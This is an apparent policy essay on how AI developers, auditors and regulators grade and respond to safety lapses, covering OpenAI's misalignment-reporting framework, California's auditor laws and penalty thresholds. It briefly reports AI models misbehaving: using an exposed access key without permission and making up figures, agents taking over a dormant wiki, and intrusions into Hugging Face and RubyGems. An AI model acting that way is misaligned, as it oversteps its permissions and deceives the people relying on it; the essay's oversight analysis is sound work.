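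No AI regulator appears to have published its own threshold for when a lapse is serious enough to act on, so for now these early judgements have a lot of influence.

### What each grader knows and wants

The developer knows the most about a lapse because it has the model, the logs and the people who remember what happened, so it can grade the severity within hours. It also gains the most from a low grade, which can spare it bad publicity, a penalty or a delayed release. Sometimes the manager who assigns the grade is the person who made the mistake.

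Staff need a safe way to object to how a lapse is graded, and someone outside the company should regrade a sample of the lapses. If a developer gives 60 lapses a low grade in a year and six of those grades are wrong, an auditor who regrades 15 at random has about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the six. Regrading doesn't help with lapses the developer never recorded.

An outside auditor sees only some of the records but can compare several companies. The developer pays the auditor, and even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, the auditor probably wants the same contract next year. A harsh grade puts that contract at risk. Missing a serious lapse could ruin the auditor's reputation, but only if somebody finds out. A regulator can make discovery more likely by having a second auditor regrade some of the first one's cases.

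The regulator usually knows the least about the model, but it can compare all the companies it supervises and doesn't depend on any of them for income. It still has reasons to prefer a low grade, which closes a file and avoids a case that the state might lose. An elected attorney general may also gain from a high grade that makes the news. Developers can contest high grades in court, but nobody has a similar reason to contest a low one. The regulator should therefore publish a short explanation when it decides not to act on a lapse that an auditor called material.

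In a sensible arrangement, the developer would propose a grade for each lapse within a few days, the auditor would regrade a sample, and the regulator could see the whole log and change any grade. If the developer and the auditor disagree, the regulator should get both sets of reasons.

### OpenAI's three tracks

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, is the most detailed recent example of a developer classifying its own problems. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The framework covers what models do, not procedural lapses such as late tests or missing documents, but a developer could classify those lapses in the same way.

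Any employee can flag a suspected case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether OpenAI should disclose it. Each case goes on one of three tracks:

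- "ready for disclosure", for cases that need little more work, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- "minor investigation", for cases that need more technical review, with a target of 12 business days;
- "larger investigation", for complex cases, with no fixed timetable.

When OpenAI publishes a report on an incident, it describes what happened, any harm, how the company found the problem and what it will do next, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that an employee who thinks a case should be public and is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

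The two targets would be a large improvement on OpenAI's past practice. The company released six reports along with the framework. In one case, a model used an exposed access key without permission to look for a county's earnings figures, failed to find them and made them up. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI took 38 to 114 days to publish the cases. If the 12 business days run from discovery, a case found on 25 May would have been public by about 10 June.

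The weakest part is the slow track, because it covers the cases that outsiders most need to know about. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Some delay is reasonable, since early details could help other attackers exploit the same weakness. OpenAI also says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. A fixed deadline for that notice would remove most of the problem, because the details could follow later.

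OpenAI's criteria for disclosure are also better suited to research than to regulation. The company wants to publish examples that may reveal weak safeguards, challenge assumptions about how models behave or help other developers spot problems. A second example of a known problem has little value by those criteria.

Something like this happened in the "wiki incident" of spring 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers later found roughly 17,000 posts there, as SiliconANGLE reports. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The first reason is reasonable, because the attack on Hugging Face had security consequences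 for another company and the wiki episode, in OpenAI's view, did not. The second is a poor reason for a low grade, because repeated behaviour shows a regulator that the developer hasn't fixed the problem, even if a researcher may learn little from it.

The main criticism of the framework is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. As ITPro points out, the company's technical staff decide whether to publish, and appeals go to its own senior leadership. OpenAI cautions that its six reports don't indicate how often its models misbehave, so outsiders can't tell how many cases staff flagged. OpenAI could partly address this by publishing, every quarter, how many cases staff flagged, how many went on each track, and why it rejected the rest.

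OpenAI accepts that the criteria need work and plans to develop more objective ones with other developers, standards bodies and regulators. It says that no industry-wide standard exists. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that the company has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines for serious incidents. Both points are fair, because a model can disobey its instructions without causing what the code would count as a serious incident.

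OpenAI's internal policy on raising concerns may matter more for lapses in procedure. According to a review by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, the policy treats violations of the Preparedness Framework as a type of "AI Safety Concern", which can reach a committee of the board. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a concern within two business days, give an update within 30 days and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. An engineer who disagrees with a low grade could use this process, but the public wouldn't necessarily hear about the concern.

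### California's new laws on auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text of one of them. That law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant is independent of the companies it assesses. An organisation may charge a developer market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also set up a procedure for suspending organisations, taking account of problems such as conflicts of interest and material misrepresentations in audit reports.

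Under the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers can choose whether to hire one of these organisations, according to a press release on the California State Senate website. Failing to meet a standard under the law doesn't by itself make anyone liable. In a lawsuit alleging that an AI system caused harm, an audit that followed such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a clean audit isn't a complete defence. The provision mentions only lawsuits that allege harm, so it doesn't settle how much an audit should count if the attorney general sues over a skipped test that hurt nobody.

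SB 813 also does little to make grading consistent. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two organisations could grade the same skipped test differently. The organisations report annually to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but don't have to list the lapses they found. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, some based on existing legal requirements and others more demanding, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The enacted text replaces the commission with working groups and a report.

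The other law, AB 1405, does bind auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which summarizes the enacted version, the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the registry, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from it and refer the case to the attorney general.

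Auditors can't audit a company if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier version of the law would have extended the job ban for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the enacted version mentions a ban only during the audit. An auditor could apparently finish a lenient report in June and start work at the same developer in July, as long as they hadn't discussed the job before finishing.

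When a legislative committee considered AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called it "premature". According to Citizen Portal, she argued that there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and that a registry without them would lead to inconsistent audits. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who testified in favour of the bill, said that registered auditors could give the public confidence in AI systems, as audited accounts do for businesses. Bennett's objection is strong because, although a registry identifies auditors and helps the state remove dishonest ones, two honest auditors can still disagree about whether a nine-day delay is material. The agency could test for this by giving every registered auditor the same invented case files and publishing how often their grades match.

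### Fixed lines and open standards

Whoever classifies a lapse needs a rule to apply. A fixed cutoff, such as "more than 14 days late", is easy to apply, and the developer can predict how a delay will be classified. But it treats a 15-day delay in a routine annual review as serious and a two-day delay in testing a model near a threshold as trivial. It also lets a developer run up to 14 days late without the delay counting as serious.

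An open standard, such as whether the lapse was likely to significantly affect the reliability of the evidence, would catch the two-day delay. But it takes longer to apply, and reviewers will disagree about what "significantly" means, as nuclear inspectors did about "more than minor".

Whether a fixed line or an open standard works better depends on how well the length of a delay indicates its importance. Length is a fairly good indicator for an incident report, because each day of delay leaves officials less time to respond. It is a much weaker indicator for an evaluation unless the regulator also knows how close the model was to a threshold and whether the developer released it in the meantime. Fixed lines therefore suit reports and documents, and open standards suit evaluations and safeguards.

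A regulator can also combine them. The developer logs every lapse, however small, and the regulator looks automatically at any that cross one of a few fixed lines. For example:

- a report is more than 14 days late;
- the developer released a model without a required evaluation;
- someone made a false statement about a safety test;
- the same kind of lapse has happened three times in a year.

Regulators then use the open standard to decide which of these need action and pick out any others in the log that look worrying. They would probably catch the two-day delay, because the log would show a high score and a release date.

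A full log also makes it easier to spot a developer that is gaming a fixed limit, such as 14 days. If delays have ordinary causes, about as many should end on days 13 and 14 as on days 15 and 16. If twelve ended on days 13 and 14 and none on the next two days, somebody at the company is probably timing them to stay within the limit.

To encourage honest logging, the regulator should promise not to seek a penalty for a minor lapse that the developer logged promptly and accurately.

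### How likely a serious lapse has to be

A regulator deciding whether to act rarely knows for certain that a lapse was serious, so it may act on a minor lapse or ignore a serious one. The right cut-off for acting depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the lapse is serious, *N* the cost of a needless action, and *M* the cost of missing a serious lapse. If the regulator acts, it pays *N* when the lapse turns out to be minor, so acting costs (1 − *p*)*N* on average. If it doesn't act, it pays *M* when the lapse turns out to be serious, which costs *pM* on average. Acting is cheaper if

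*pM* > (1 − *p*)*N*

which is the same as

*p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*)

If a needless action does 1 unit of harm and a missed serious lapse does 9, the regulator should act when the chance that a lapse is serious is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At that cut-off, acting and not acting do equal harm. Among 100 lapses that each have a 10% chance of being serious, acting on all of them would mean 90 needless actions on average, or 90 units of harm. Ignoring them all would mean missing ten serious lapses on average, which is also 90 units.

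The formula assumes that acting on a serious lapse prevents the whole loss. If acting prevents only half of it, the regulator should replace 9 with 4.5, which raises the cut-off to about 18%.

Nobody knows precisely how bad a missed serious lapse is compared with a needless action. If it is 90 times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 1%, and if it is 0.9 times as bad, the cut-off rises to 53%. A regulator therefore can't use the formula to set an exact cut-off, but it is useful for finding out why people disagree. An official who would act at 2% is treating a missed serious lapse as 49 times as bad as a needless action, while a colleague who would wait for 40% is treating it as one and a half times as bad. They may agree on every fact about the lapse, in which case more evidence about the model won't settle their disagreement.

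The cut-off should be much lower for an inquiry than for a fine. A needless inquiry takes a letter and a few days of work, but if the regulator doesn't ask, nobody may ever look at the lapse again. Ratings of 1 and 9 seem plausible for the harm from these two errors, which would put the cut-off for an inquiry at 10%. A needless fine punishes a company unfairly, may lead to a defeat in court and teaches other companies to keep quiet. Failing to impose a deserved fine also does less harm than failing to inquire, because by that stage the developer has usually run the missing test and added any safeguards it needed, so the regulator mainly loses deterrence. If the harms are rated 6 and 4, the cut-off for a fine is 60%.

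In the earlier example of the rerun hacking test, the 29% chance that a timely result would have reached the threshold falls between the 10% and 60% cut-offs. To impose a fine, the state must also prove that a violation occurred, even if the lapse was very likely serious.

A needless inquiry does more harm when the regulator is busier, because every hour spent on a harmless case is taken from another one. An office with two technical experts might have to use a cut-off of 20% or 30%. It should be open about the fact that its budget is the reason, so that developers don't conclude that lapses below the cut-off were acceptable.

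### Six possible responses

The responses range from a note on file to taking a model out of use.

| Response | What the regulator does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Keeps the entry and takes no other step | Short delay, nothing released in the meantime |
| Question | Asks for an explanation or records | The importance of the lapse is unclear |
| Cure period | Sets a date for fixing the problem, with no penalty if the developer meets it | First-time gap in a document or procedure |
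| Corrective order | Requires a particular step, such as rerunning a test | The developer hasn't fixed the problem or can't be trusted to |
| Penalty | Seeks a fine | Deliberate, repeated or dangerous lapse |
| Restriction | Limits or stops the use of a model until it is safe | The model may be dangerous now |

The regulator restricts a model to protect people from it, and fines a company to change how the company behaves. If a developer honestly missed a dangerous result, the regulator may need to restrict the model the same day but impose little or no fine. If an executive lied about a harmless model, the company deserves a fine, but taking the model off the market would protect nobody. Starting at the top row and moving down one each time the developer fails to respond therefore works for a missing document, but not for every lapse.

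Cure periods are risky when a model is already in use. If a regulator gives a developer 30 days to run a missing biological-weapons test, the public has a model that hasn't been tested for that risk for another 30 days. The regulator could give the developer 30 days to correct its documents while requiring stronger safeguards immediately. Companies may also wait to fix lapses until they are caught, since they can fix the first one without penalty. Allowing only one cure period for each kind of lapse would limit such delays.

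The available responses depend on the regulator. SB 53 provides for civil penalties, so an attorney general who wants to change a developer's practices may need to sue under a different law, as in California's suit against OpenAI, or negotiate a settlement. A settlement may often be better because a developer can agree to rerun a test within a week, while a court might take months to order it. The European Commission can restrict a model early in a case, but only when the danger is urgent.

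### Credit for self-reporting

Regulators often reduce a penalty if the company reports its own violation. This is especially useful in AI, where regulators can see little on their own. But the reduction has to be large to work. Suppose the fine for a lapse is $1 million and the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering it without help. Staying silent costs the company $200,000 on average, so if it cares only about fines, it will report the lapse only if the reduction is more than 80%.

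A regulator can offer a smaller discount if it raises the expected penalty for hiding a lapse. If the company would pay $2 million for a lapse that it hid, for instance because the state treats the cover-up as a separate violation, hiding it costs $400,000 on average, and a discount of just over 60% is enough to make reporting cheaper. If auditors and whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a discount of just over 50% is enough even without the higher fine. Both approaches are better than a very large discount, because a company that expects to pay only $200,000 for each lapse it reports has less reason to avoid lapses.

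One way companies can abuse the credit is to wait until a journalist or researcher is about to publish, then report the lapse the day before. The Business Times notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Late confirmation is useful to the public, but it shouldn't earn credit, because the incident is already public. A fair rule would give credit only if the company had no good reason to expect the lapse to come out soon.

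A developer could also report 200 trivial lapses and put the serious one on page 90. The regulator can require developers to list their reports in order of importance, and refuse credit for a serious lapse that a developer placed near the bottom without a good reason. If the developer describes a skipped test as a "documentation gap", the credit should cover only a documentation gap. Credit should also shrink each time a company reports the same kind of lapse. Otherwise, the company could keep repeating the lapse with little penalty by reporting it each time.

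The credit should reduce the penalty but not the lapse's grade. Otherwise the record would show the lapse as minor, and a reviewer looking for a pattern two years later would miss it.

### Four lapses from start to finish

Suppose four large developers each have one lapse, and none has had a similar lapse before. Each developer's framework requires stronger safeguards if a model scores at least 50% on a dangerous-capability test, and all the models were publicly available with ordinary safeguards.

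One developer sends the state an incident report on day 16, one day late. It had already phoned the office with the main facts on day 3.

Another developer forgets to run a hacking test and notices nine days after release. It runs the test that day, and its model scores 47%. The next morning, the developer tells the attorney general and corrects its system card. The 29% chance that a timely test would have reached the threshold is enough to justify questions. The attorney general could ask the developer to run the test ten more times and to use stronger safeguards until it has the results.

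A third developer writes in its system card that an outside laboratory tested the final model for biological dangers, as its framework requires. No laboratory did, and the executive who approved the card knew this. When a laboratory eventually tests the model, it scores 8%.

The tests of seriousness give different results for this lapse. An outside evaluation would not have changed the decision to release the model, and skipping it added almost no danger. But the false statement was material, because customers and researchers would care whether an independent laboratory had checked the model. The attorney general shouldn't average these results into "moderate", because each one bears on a different part of the response. The low score of 8% is a good reason not to restrict the model. The lie justifies a penalty and a check of the developer's other statements about testing, since the score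 doesn't show whether those are true.

The last developer mislabels a file and skips the biological-weapons test on its final model. Its system card reports the early version's score as the final model's. An auditor notices after 60 days, and the final model then scores 61% on the missed test. The restriction this developer faces isn't a punishment, and it ends once the stronger safeguards are working. That is the answer if the developer complains that the company that lied faces no restriction.

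| | Report one day late | Hacking test nine days late | False claim of outside testing | Biological test skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty broken | Incident deadline | Framework | Framework; ban on false statements | Framework; possibly the ban on false statements |
| Prejudice test | None, because officials had the main facts | Possible, at about 29% | Same decision, but the public lost an independent check | Yes, because 61% required stronger safeguards |
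| Harm test | No added risk apparent | Some, for nine days | Almost none | High, for 60 days |
| Information test | Immaterial | Possibly material until corrected | Material | Material, though an honest mistake may be excused |
| Intent | Honest | Honest and self-reported | Deliberate | Honest |
| Response | Record | Question, with repeat tests and temporary safeguards | Penalty and corrected card; no restriction | Immediate restriction and corrective order; small penalty, if any |
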